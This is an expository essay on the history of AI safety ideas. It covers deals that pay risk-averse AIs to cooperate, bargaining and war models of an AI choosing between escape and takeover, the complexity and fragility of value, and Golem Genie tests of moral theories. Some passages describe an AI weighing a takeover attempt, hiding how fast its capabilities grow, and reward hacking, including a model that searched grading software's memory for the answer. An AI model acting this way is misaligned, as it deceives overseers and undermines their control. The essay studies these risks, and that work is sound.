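Shulman took the idea further in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, an abstract for the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. Designers face a "bootstrap problem" if they want an AI to make exactly the choices they would, because an early system has not yet learned the concepts they would need to describe their preferences to it. Shulman suggested using the resource drive instead. If people securely control the resources, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to do what they ask in exchange for some, much as employees with different hobbies all work for a salary. Designers could then pick whichever goal was easiest to engineer. A sufficiently powerful AI could seize the resources, so the scheme is for AIs that are unsure they could do this, and it works best if they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a safe smaller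 amount to a gamble on a larger one. Shulman claimed that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, very different utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources.

Anna Salamon gave the argument for this in a ten-minute talk on joint work that she described as mostly Shulman's. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, she imagined a "baby AGI" in a box that thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe if it tries, and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward, which her slide showed as a lollipop. By the formula above, the AI stays in the box only if it values the lollipop more than four fifths as much as the universe.

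Salamon pointed out that most people have similar preferences, odd as they sound. She cited Posner's question of whether one would prefer a happy life in the United States for certain or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. Most people apparently choose the ordinary life. Salamon would take the gamble herself, but she expected anyone to refuse if the chance were small enough, say one in $10^{20}$.

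People's preferences are weak evidence about machines, so the paper also considers a family of artificial goals. Each AI in the family wants copies of some genome, but copies beyond the first $n$ add nothing. If $n$ is small enough that a trillionth of the universe can hold all $n$ copies, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of getting all of it. If $n$ is as large as the universe can hold, the whole universe is worth a trillion times as much to the AI as a trillionth of it, so the AI prefers the gamble.

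In the cases in between, a limit on what an AI wants helps prevent an attack only if the limit is close to what people can spare. Suppose the limit is a hundredth of what the universe can hold, and people offer a trillionth. The offer satisfies one ten-billionth of the AI's goal, so the AI attacks unless its chance of success is smaller than that.

Salamon thought that goals with an enormous limit might still lead to caution. An AI that wants $10^{200}$ copies can't get anywhere near that in the universe as we know it. If it assigns even a $10^{-20}$ probability to exotic physics that would open up vastly more resources, that possibility outweighs everything else it could do, so it would spend what it has on physics experiments. Twice as much matter probably doesn't double the chance that the experiments succeed, so resources have diminishing value to it. She concluded that the resource drive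 is general but weaker than one might expect.

How steeply returns diminish matters a great deal. If the chance of success in those experiments grew with the square root of the resources, 1% of the universe would give the AI 10% of the value of owning it all, and it would attack if its chance of winning were above 10%. To raise that threshold to 95%, people would have to hand over about 90% of the universe. Many goals have diminishing returns, as Shulman and Salamon argued, but returns that diminish steeply enough to satisfy an AI with few resources are a much more specific property, and designers would probably have to build it in deliberately.

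### Building an AI that is cheap to satisfy

A recent proposal for doing so comes from Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which suggests that companies train their AIs to treat resources as having diminishing value, so that they would take \$40 for sure over a half chance of \$100. The two authors' ideal is a utility function of the form

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how quickly more money stops mattering. This function never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. With their example value of $\alpha=0.01$, \$500 already brings the AI to about 0.993, so the rest of the universe can add less than 1%. If it is sure of the \$500 and would otherwise get nothing, it attacks only when it puts its chances above 99.3%.

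Making an AI more risk-averse doesn't always make it safer. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394 or steal \$10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI with $\alpha=0.01$ cooperates, but one with a much higher $\alpha$ values \$10 nearly as much as \$394, so it steals because theft is more likely to pay off.

They do not expect anyone to match the formula exactly, and think it would be enough for an AI to loosely prefer a likely salary to a rebellion that is less likely to succeed. They are cautiously optimistic about training this preference, partly because the target is broad and choices between sums of money are easy to grade. But developers can only reward an AI for its choices between small sums, because they can't set up a real choice between a salary and control of the world. An AI might learn to be careful with \$100 and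 still treat the largest prize differently, and developers couldn't tell this from its behaviour in training.

Another hope is that some AIs will turn out to be easy to satisfy without anyone planning it. Developers train models by giving high scores to good answers, and a model may come to want the score itself. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this want to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but a good person can have it, and it becomes dangerous mainly when someone has to lie or steal to eat. Developers could give a score-seeking model top scores on every task unless they catch it undermining them, with a small bonus for good work. If the model wants its scores to be used in training, they could compute the training update without applying it to the model they use.

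Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes offering a model real choices between lotteries to find out what would satisfy it. Researchers look for a reward that the model values about as much as a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing it most prefers. In the notation used above, they try to set $C$ at about 99% of $W$, at least for the preferences they know about.

The post's author tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, after showing it a draft of the proposal. While answering a question about the Stamp Act, the model could choose either a \$50 donation to charity, with \$5 extra for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences. In one of two runs it reluctantly picked the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. A summary of its reasoning in one run suggested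 that it saw such preferences as unwelcome. Two runs can't show whether the model had no cheap wants or was unwilling to report them. Redwood Research considers finding out what an AI wants the biggest current obstacle to the proposal.

The online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the opposing case in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A person can get enough oxygen but may also want to improve the world without limit, so their desires as a whole can't be satisfied. Similarly, if an AI has many wants and even one is never fully met, it has a use for everything else in the universe. That want might be for certainty. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend extra energy becoming more certain that it was red, and then build defences to stop anyone painting it blue.

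The argument is right that such an AI would have a use for more resources, but that is not yet a sufficient reason to risk a fight. Suppose the wants an AI can satisfy with few resources are worth 95 points, and one insatiable want could add at most 5 more if the AI owned the universe. The AI is never satisfied, but it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 95%. If the insatiable want could add 9,905 points, the threshold drops below 1%, and meeting all the other wants makes hardly any difference. The dispute therefore depends on how much the unmet want is worth compared with everything else, and a limit on the AI's total utility, like the one in Thornley and MacAskill's function, would have to cover that want too.

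The same page has a better objection to the word "cheap". An AI content with a few solar systems wants little compared with what the universe contains, but it starts on Earth, and the most convenient way to reach those solar systems might be to use up the Earth first. It might also see people as a threat, since they could build a rival superintelligence. Shulman's proposal requires demands that people can meet with resources they can spare.

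Redwood Research adds that partial success carries a danger. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation takes little to satisfy and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the 90% leaves the wish for power to determine what the AI does next. The AI could still lose what it is being given if it gets caught, which makes it more careful than an AI that wants only power, but it could also make it more patient.

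### Would the AI believe the promise?

Up to this point the payment for cooperation has been certain. If the AI thinks there is only a probability $q$ that people will keep their word, and a kept promise would be worth $R$ to it, then with $F=0$ it attacks when

$$p>q\,\frac{R}{W}$$

Suppose an AI values winning a fight at 100 and a kept promise at 95. If it gives people only a 60% chance of keeping the promise, it attacks when it puts its own chance of winning above 57%. When the payment would satisfy it completely, $R$ equals $W$, and the AI attacks if it thinks it is more likely to win than people are to keep their promise.

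The first limitation Salamon listed for the plan was that people might not keep their promises. They might go back on the deal and shut the AI down as soon as they realised it had found a loophole, or society might be too unstable to keep any long promise. She thought smaller promises, and those people can keep quickly, were more trustworthy.

An offer to an AI is more credible when the AI needs little to be satisfied. Thornley and MacAskill first consider an AI that values every unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over. To get it to cooperate, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Keeping that promise would be ruinous, and the AI may well not believe it. An AI that did receive that share would also be in a good position to take the rest.

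Then they take the AI with $\alpha=0.01$, which also has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay. Its utility from a successful rebellion is practically 1, so a payment of $x$ dollars is enough if

$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right)>0.5$$

The price of cooperation is about \$394, or about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. With 60% trust instead of 51%, the price falls to about \$180. For an AI 10,000 times less averse to risk, it is \$3.94 million, or roughly \$1,000 a day, which may still be a bargain for a day of superintelligent work. People could pay many times these amounts to allow for mistakes and build up a record of paying them.

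A developer's good record of payment may not persuade an AI that can't check it. Developers control nearly everything a model sees and learns, so, as Redwood Research notes, a model could reasonably suspect that they planted its memory of past payments. It might also wonder whether they would keep paying once they no longer needed its trust. An employee who doubts the firm can ask former employees or go to court, but a model in a test environment has no obvious equivalent.

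People can also raise the threshold by making theft less attractive. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. It prefers stealing the zinc to paying for it if nobody will punish the theft. If enforcing the law costs people less than the harm of letting the theft go, the threat of punishment is credible, and even a misaligned AI does better to trade. If punishment costs more than the zinc is worth, people will put up with the loss, and the AI can foresee that. A stronger AI would cost more to punish, so the threat becomes less credible as the need for it grows.

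Better ways of making binding commitments would seem to help with all of this, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can also be used for harm. An AI that can prove it will erase a secret after reading it is easier to trust, but being able to prove it will carry out a threat could help it extort people. If two sides have both bound themselves not to back down, they may have no way out of a crisis.

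### What happens as the AI grows stronger

Shulman's comparison concerns a single decision, but an AI that is weak today may be strong next year. Salamon described a middle range of power in which deals are possible. People don't need a deal with an AI much weaker than they are, and a deal fails once the AI is more likely to succeed in escaping than people are to keep their word.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, studies this middle range with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. Suppose the pot is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both think their chances are even, each expects 40 from a war, and any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 is better for both.

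Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the usual reasons why states fail to find such a split are especially strong between people and AIs. One reason is disagreement about who would win. If the AI puts its chances at 80% and people put them at 30%, the AI expects 70 from a war and people expect 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and such a war would have no precedent. Overconfidence is also a problem for Shulman's argument, because an AI's decision depends on its own estimate of its chances. Redwood Research suspects that overconfidence is common in current models, which readily take on tasks too ambitious for them to finish reliably.

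The other obstacle is a shift in power. Suppose that people would win a fight today with 90% probability but only 10% a year from now. The stakes are 100 this year and 100 next year, the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on, and each side loses 5 by fighting. If people fight now, they expect $0.9\times 200-5=175$. If they keep the peace, they get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 85 from fighting, so it will demand at least that much and leave people at most 15, for a total of no more than 115. People therefore do better to fight now. The AI would gladly promise to take less next year, but by then nothing could make it keep the promise. An AI that foresees this has reason to hide how quickly it is improving. The danger in this example comes from people's incentives as much as the AI's, and a satiable AI would largely avoid it, since it would have little reason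 to demand 85.

Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities and measuring them better. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly sure of winning. They propose that, before such an AI exists, people pay less powerful AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to help with research on making their successors safe. A less powerful AI might even be the same AI earlier in its training, when it knows that the training could fail or that an apparent chance to escape might be a test.

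On the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader objected that such deals would remove the warning shots. If every AI that might lose a fight takes the money instead, the first rebellion anyone sees will be one nobody can stop. The reply was that an AI paid to give compelling evidence of its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. It might, but the public could find a caught escape attempt more convincing than a paid confession, particularly if the AI had earned more by confessing.

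Some writers would go further than wages and give AIs legal status. Goldstein considers citizenship in existing countries, or a democratic state for AIs. A state with territory might also make a war easier to limit, because agreements to spare cities or respect a border depend on both sides having them, and AIs may have neither. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AIs could hold assets. This gives an AI something to lose, because an A-corp that misbehaves can be dissolved and its assets confiscated.

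An AI could use the same assets to fund an attack. Suppose an AI would get 10 from cooperating and attacks because it has a 30% chance of winning. If legal rights raise the value of cooperation to 40 but the property it gains raises its chances to 45%, it still attacks and is more likely to win. *How to Count AIs* answers that misaligned AIs would want resources anyway and would otherwise gather them in less visible ways. It adds that A-corps that profit from trade would have their own reasons to stop rogue AIs. Redwood Research prefers small payments within the developer's control, partly because they don't give ambitious AIs the right to outcompete people in the economy. Confiscation, like any other sanction, works only while the courts can enforce it against the AI that owns the assets.

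## Why safe AI was said to need complex values (2011)

Bargains and threats restrain an AI only while people can offer it something or stop it. After that, people's safety depends on the AI's goals. Most possible goals take no account of people, but engineers do not pick a goal at random, so the Singularity Institute needed a reason to think that well-meaning engineers would get the goal wrong too.

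*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) recommended that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail. The paper takes up six pages in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, and a longer version is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Yudkowsky had noticed that many people, when they first hear of the problem of Friendly AI, propose a simple design that they think is enough. Others reject the problem because they think it is unnecessary or wrong to constrain our creations. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved, but not simply.

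### An AI trained on smiles

Simple designs look adequate because people imagine the AI reading its instructions and working out what its programmers must have meant. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Ghosts in the Machine* gives an example from chess. A machine can't judge moves until somebody builds the part that does so, which means programmers who play badly can't just tell it to make whatever moves it thinks are good. Likewise, if the code rewards smiles but the programmers only cared about smiles as a sign of happiness, no separate part of the machine will correct the mistake.

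The smiles come from a 2001 journal article in which Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed an alternative to laws for robots. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

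Yudkowsky was already attacking the idea in May 2003, when he wrote, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. The scheme would appear to work, he argued, until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins and expected to win the resulting fight. In the 2006 draft of his chapter on global risk, he changed the example to a galaxy filled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the mistake to a possibly apocryphal story in which US Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to spot cloudy days.

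Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns whatever brings it reward, with one particular kind of neural network. He also thought the scenario was inconsistent, because a machine able to take over the galaxy would recognise people at least as well as we do and so would hardly mistake a few molecules for a person. According to *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's later account of the dispute, Hibbard attributed such contradictions to a "preference for drama over reason".

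Yudkowsky's answer, which Hibbard quoted at length in his message of 15 June 2006, was that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone else would like. He invented a small training set with three human smiles marked plus and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked minus. The machine later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, and several galaxies and nanofactories. The rules "human smile" and "smile-shaped" both fit the training data perfectly, but they classify the smiley faces differently.

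The training data are logically consistent with all $2^{18}=262{,}144$ ways to sort the eighteen new items into plus and minus. In practice a learning system favours some rules, often the simpler ones, but "smile-shaped" is if anything simpler than "human smile". The machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person, but it has no information that the difference matters to its trainers, and greater intelligence would not supply that information.

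Correcting the machine later may be impossible. In the scenario in Yudkowsky's message of 6 June 2006, the AI cannot make molecular smiley faces at first, so its trainers cannot mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, the number of smileys far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard had already given up hard-wired recognition. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgements. Another set would learn to make people happy by those criteria. He argued that because people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, a machine rewarded for matching that consensus would also learn that smiley faces are not human. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with the reward for agreement, because tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could take the place of the people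 who were supposed to agree.

Hibbard had some reason to feel misread. His proposal never required a primitive network, and he told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. But his defence relies on the machine's general intelligence to improve its recognition of happiness, even though he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, improving the means will not correct a bad motive.

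*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, objects that scenarios like this one depend on a strange definition of intelligence. The definition is narrow, since the literature on AI drives uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving a goal, whatever the goal is. In the longer version of his paper, Yudkowsky remarks that calling an outcome stupid only expresses how low it ranks in one's own preferences. If the word "intelligence" is taken to include good sense, the machine in the example no longer counts as intelligent, but it is just as dangerous.

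Hibbard later worked on these problems himself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) used equations to describe unintended and harmful AI behaviour and proposed designs to avoid it. By then Hibbard listed MIRI among his affiliations.

### Frankena's list

An AI that recognised happiness perfectly would still pursue only happiness. As evidence that people value other things too, Yudkowsky cited the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

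The complexity of value is the claim that no short description covers all of this. The measure used is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A short program can produce a million digits of pi, but almost certainly not the results of a particular million coin tosses. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, applies the claim to an AI that must act well without further information from people, and whose goal would therefore have to contain a great deal of data.

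Most items on the list could be seen as means to one or two others, but a link that holds among the options people ordinarily have can break when an AI has many more. Freedom, for example, makes people happier, so an AI pursuing happiness might be expected to give them freedom. Arbital recommends looking for other ways to get the happiness. A weak AI that could only make people slightly freer might well do so, but a powerful one could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would add nothing.

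Arbital also describes a teacher explaining to an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. The teacher objects that friendships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each correction supplies a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

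For the further claim that no clever principle will compress all these facts, Arbital offers a counting argument. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, and fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, so the proportion of strings that such programs can produce is below

$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}}=2^{-79}$$

Arbital gives the much looser bound of one in 1,024. Both figures apply to strings in general, but human values are not a random string. Tables of planetary positions also look complicated, yet they follow from a few equations. The stronger reason to doubt that human values have a short description is that, although evolution is a simple process, what it left in people depends on a long series of accidents. According to Arbital, a short program might find human values by re-running the evolution of countless intelligent species until one turned out like us, but this would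 be useless to an engineer and terrible for those species.

Some philosophers might still expect a simple principle to underlie these values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argued that moral realism and simple value go well together, and that the forum was overconfident in dismissing the combination. The commenter cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. The warning about overconfidence is fair, but these figures do not show how many philosophers believe in a simple principle, since a realist can believe that everything on Frankena's list is objectively good.

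Another complaint is that Yudkowsky was attacking a position nobody held, since no serious researcher would give an AI a trivially simple goal. This is largely right about Hibbard, whose conditions by 2006 included counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would have no motive to kill the miserable, and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. But simple proposals did exist. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading AI researcher who later co-edited the volume containing Yudkowsky's paper, suggested that an AI should seek to improve its compression of what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could instead build devices that encrypt a very regular stream of data and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, and would then compress enormously.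 The AI could repeat this indefinitely.

### Boredom as a test case

The fragility of value is a separate claim, that leaving out one part of human values could make a future nearly worthless. Imagine ten values, and let $v_i$ between 0 and 1 measure how well a future does on value $i$. Its overall worth might be an average or a product:

$$V_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}v_i,\qquad V_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{10}v_i$$

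If an AI achieves nine of ten values perfectly and the tenth not at all, the average of its scores is 0.9 and their product is zero. The values are equally complex in both cases, so complexity doesn't imply fragility. Arbital's example in support of the product is an AI that knows everything about a life well lived except that somebody must be conscious to live it.

Consciousness is an easy example, because most people would agree that nothing else on the list matters much without it. Yudkowsky chose a harder one, boredom, for his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. People want novelty, and according to LessWrong's *complexity of value*, a future with all our values except that one might consist of individuals replaying a single optimal experience forever.

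The reason is a standard trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Suppose an AI tries each of 1,000 experiences 100 times to find the best, which takes 100,000 trials. If it has a billion trials in all and spends the rest repeating the best one, 99.99% of them go to the same experience. This is the right policy if the millionth repetition is worth as much as the first, but for people it usually isn't, and the AI would have to account for that.

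Readers on LessWrong objected that almost any capable agent would get bored without being programmed to. They argued that an agent that keeps repeating itself gets stuck, so an AI that mined gold would have reason to explore new places and techniques, and exploring a galaxy would keep it busy for a very long time. They have a point about behaviour, since a civilisation of gold-mining machines might look inventive for millions of years. But the machines would explore only what might help them mine gold, and they would stop when further exploration no longer helped. They would also have no reason to arrange varied lives for anyone else.

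It is less clear that the endless replay would be worthless. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would call it close to ideal, and many others might consider it a great waste but still worth something. The claim that human values are fragile is about how they combine when an AI pushes them to extremes, and the only way to measure that is to ask people to imagine the result. Goertzel, who had called human values fairly robust, could reasonably doubt that the example settled the question.

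The title of "Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome" points to another difficulty, which a small calculation brings out. Let an agent divide $R$ units of resources between pleasure and variety, with the value of pleasure growing in proportion to what it spends and the value of variety growing only with the square root:

$$U=(R-y)+100\sqrt{y}$$

The best choice is to spend $y=2{,}500$ on variety however large $R$ is. That is a quarter of the total with 10,000 units and 0.00025% with a billion. An agent with complex values could therefore fill nearly the whole universe with one thing. If human values were like this, leaving out variety would lose almost no value at the largest scale, and the boredom example would fail. Leaving out pleasure would still be a disaster. The result weakens the case for fragility but helps engineers less, because they would still need to know which value came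 to dominate.

### The reply to leaving AIs free

In the longer version of his paper, Yudkowsky responds to AI researchers who think it provincial to give a machine "our values", and who want future minds to develop freely and have their desires respected. He points out that this wish is itself a human value. Natural selection does nothing to ease a gazelle's agony as it dies, and an AI with the goal of making paperclips would never consider whether that goal was too narrow. If designers leave an AI's goals to chance, the result will probably be a universe without the diversity these researchers hoped to protect.

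This answers the charge of provincialism well, but it leaves open what "human values" includes. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard mentioned groups who wish for the extinction or subjugation of others. He thought designers might have to perform "semantic surgery" on human values before giving them to an AI. Someone would then have to decide what to cut. Hibbard worried more about an AI that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners very accurately than about one that failed to learn human values.

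Yudkowsky proposed that an AI learn in detail from human values "as a basis for further normalization and reflection", so that it would start from what people value now and work towards what they would endorse on further thought. The Institute's writers called such a procedure value extrapolation. This approach is compatible with complexity of value, which rules out short goals written by hand but allows an AI to get the missing data from people.

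Daniel Dewey presented a formal version of value learning at the same conference. His agent is uncertain which utility function is correct and averages over the candidates. In simplified form, it chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P(U\mid o)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given what the agent observes in outcome $o$. The designers no longer have to write $U$, but they must specify what counts as evidence about it. If they count a smile as evidence of value, the agent will again make molecular smiley faces.

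### From worthless futures to extinction

The claims about value give a reason to expect that a machine's goal would leave out people's welfare, which the resource argument lacked. If human values are complex, an arbitrary goal is very unlikely to include them, so a machine with such a goal is dangerous even if it isn't hostile. In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser called extinction "a convergent outcome of billions of possible goal systems". He compared getting the first superintelligence to serve human values with making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

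If human value is fragile, even goals that designers choose with care are dangerous. Suppose designers have an independent 95% chance of getting each of twenty parts of human value right. They get all twenty right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If any single omission ruins the future, that is their chance of success. If each omission only subtracts some value, they can expect to secure 95% of the total. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the claim that value is fragile, and the main evidence for that claim is a set of imagined futures.

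A future can be worthless even if people survive. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes a terrible example, in which an AI turns people into blobs of perpetual orgasm. Hibbard used this distinction to ask how narrow the target really was if the aim was only to avoid extinction. He argued that nearly everyone ranks human extinction close to the bottom, so an AI that learned people's preferences would not kill them for their atoms, however designers combined those preferences.

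Muehlhauser replied that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that some philosophers would prefer a painless end to humanity to continued suffering. He also asked whether people with radically enhanced minds, or copies of minds running on computers, would count as human. Hibbard answered that people who want to die mostly see no other way out of their troubles, and that a powerful AI could offer them one. Hibbard's argument seems right for an AI that has adopted human preferences, even roughly, because survival is an easier target for it than a good future. But that offers no protection from an AI that has learned those preferences and does not act on them.

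### Language models that know what people value

Hibbard told Muehlhauser in April 2012 that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, provided the request to learn them made sense, but added that "capability does not imply motivation". The disagreement has since become practical because language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, can explain why nobody wants a galaxy filled with smiley faces.

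In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that GPT-4 was evidence against the Institute's older view. GPT-4 could judge most everyday outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would, and engineers could consult it, so they had something close to the function that earlier papers had described as extremely hard to write. Barnett did not claim that the Institute's researchers had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its predictions.

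The 2006 messages support each of them in part. Yudkowsky did write then that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile. But his example with the training data is about missing information, and language models have much of that information before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. Engineers can now use the model's existing concept of "human happiness" instead of conveying it with three pictures, which makes it easier to specify what the model should pursue. The success of language models does not show that values are simple, however, since a network with billions of parameters trained on a large part of the internet is very far from a short description.

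Recent evidence shows that a model can know what people want and do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports such cases. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, and in one attempt it searched the grading software's memory for the correct answer and returned that. When METR's researchers asked models about this kind of behaviour, the models recognised that users would not want it. This is a small-scale example of the distinction Muehlhauser drew. It also resembles Hibbard's problem, because the developers had rewarded a score that stood in for what they wanted.

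Values may also be more closely linked than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

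The narrow training presumably did not erase what the model knew about human values, but it changed how the model acted across many subjects at once. That is worrying because a small mistake in training could do the same. It also gives some support to the hope that developers can instil good values all at once, without specifying every item on Frankena's list. Anthropic is trying something like this with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it explains at length why it wants them to behave in certain ways. The models' good conduct in ordinary use is encouraging, but people can still correct these systems, and Yudkowsky said in 2003 that a badly chosen goal would appear to work under those conditions.

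## Moral theories tested on an all-powerful machine (2012)

An engineer who accepts that happiness alone is too narrow a goal might turn to moral philosophy. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm ask what would happen if somebody programmed a moral theory into a machine that nobody could stop. They take several well-known theories in turn and imagine the machine following each one exactly. The results are mostly worlds that hardly anyone would want. The chapter appeared in a Springer volume as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with a commentary by Jordi Vallverdú, according to the contents list on *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a page by Eric Steinhart, one of the volume's editors.

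Muehlhauser and Helm avoid the word "superintelligence" because "intelligence" has favorable connotations. In the surveys they cite, people associate it with being creative, careful and correct, and think intelligent people are less likely to be dishonest. Because people like intelligence, they tend to credit a more intelligent thing with other good qualities. AI researchers do this too. J. Storrs Hall, for example, suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, citing as partial evidence that criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this correlation may come from human brains and societies, in which case it is weak evidence about machines.

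Their own term is "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving whatever goals it has in a wide variety of environments. If its goal is to make paperclips, the definition gives no reason to expect that it will be honest about making them, decide that it has enough, or listen to a moral argument. It need not even be conscious. The term removes one unearned assumption but adds another, that the machine has a goal and pursues it as far as it can. A footnote explains that the machine has a utility function over states of the world, which excludes the reinforcement learners of the time because they might seize control of their own reward.

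### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie, which announces that it will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader has nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call it the *Golem Genie*, after the creature of Jewish folklore that did exactly as its master told it. To show the trouble this causes, they cite a golem in a Terry Pratchett novel that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

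Fifty years is not long, given that every moral theory so far has met with counterexamples. If only pleasure matters, people ought to plug themselves into a machine that supplies it. A strict theory of duty might forbid breaking a lunch appointment to save the victim of a car crash. People who hold these theories usually make an exception when the result is absurd, but the all-powerful genie would follow the theory anyway.

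Muehlhauser and Helm trace the danger to two properties. *Superpower* means that the machine can reshape reality, so it achieves its goals by efficient methods nobody expected. *Literalness* means that it recognises only precise specifications and acts without common sense. Each property makes the other more dangerous. A weak machine that took "maximise pleasure" literally might hand out chocolate, and a powerful one with common sense might ask what the instruction meant.

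In a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the legal philosopher John Danaher turned the thought experiment into a numbered argument. Its first premise, which he found fairly uncontroversial, is that we are probably doomed if something is vastly more powerful than us and has goals that undermine ours. The other premises are that a superintelligent AI would probably be that powerful and would probably have such goals. Danaher noted that some people dispute the premise about power because they think engineers could confine a superintelligence to answering questions. The tests of moral theories support only the premise about goals.

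Danaher also saw a problem with the obvious remedy of programming the AI to want what we want. Some people want to hurt others, so an AI that adopted everybody's goals would not be safe. He suggested a more charitable version of this remedy, in which engineers give the AI the best moral goals or rules available.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

*Hedonistic utilitarianism* tells an agent to produce as much pleasure as possible, so the outcome depends on how the programmers define pleasure. They might base the definition on the neuroscience of the human brain. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, a sensation becomes pleasant only when small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to it. People would survive under this definition because the machine would need living human brains, but it could use drugs or surgery to apply the maximum gloss to everything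 they feel. It could also rebuild their brains so that an easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, gave them maximum pleasure.

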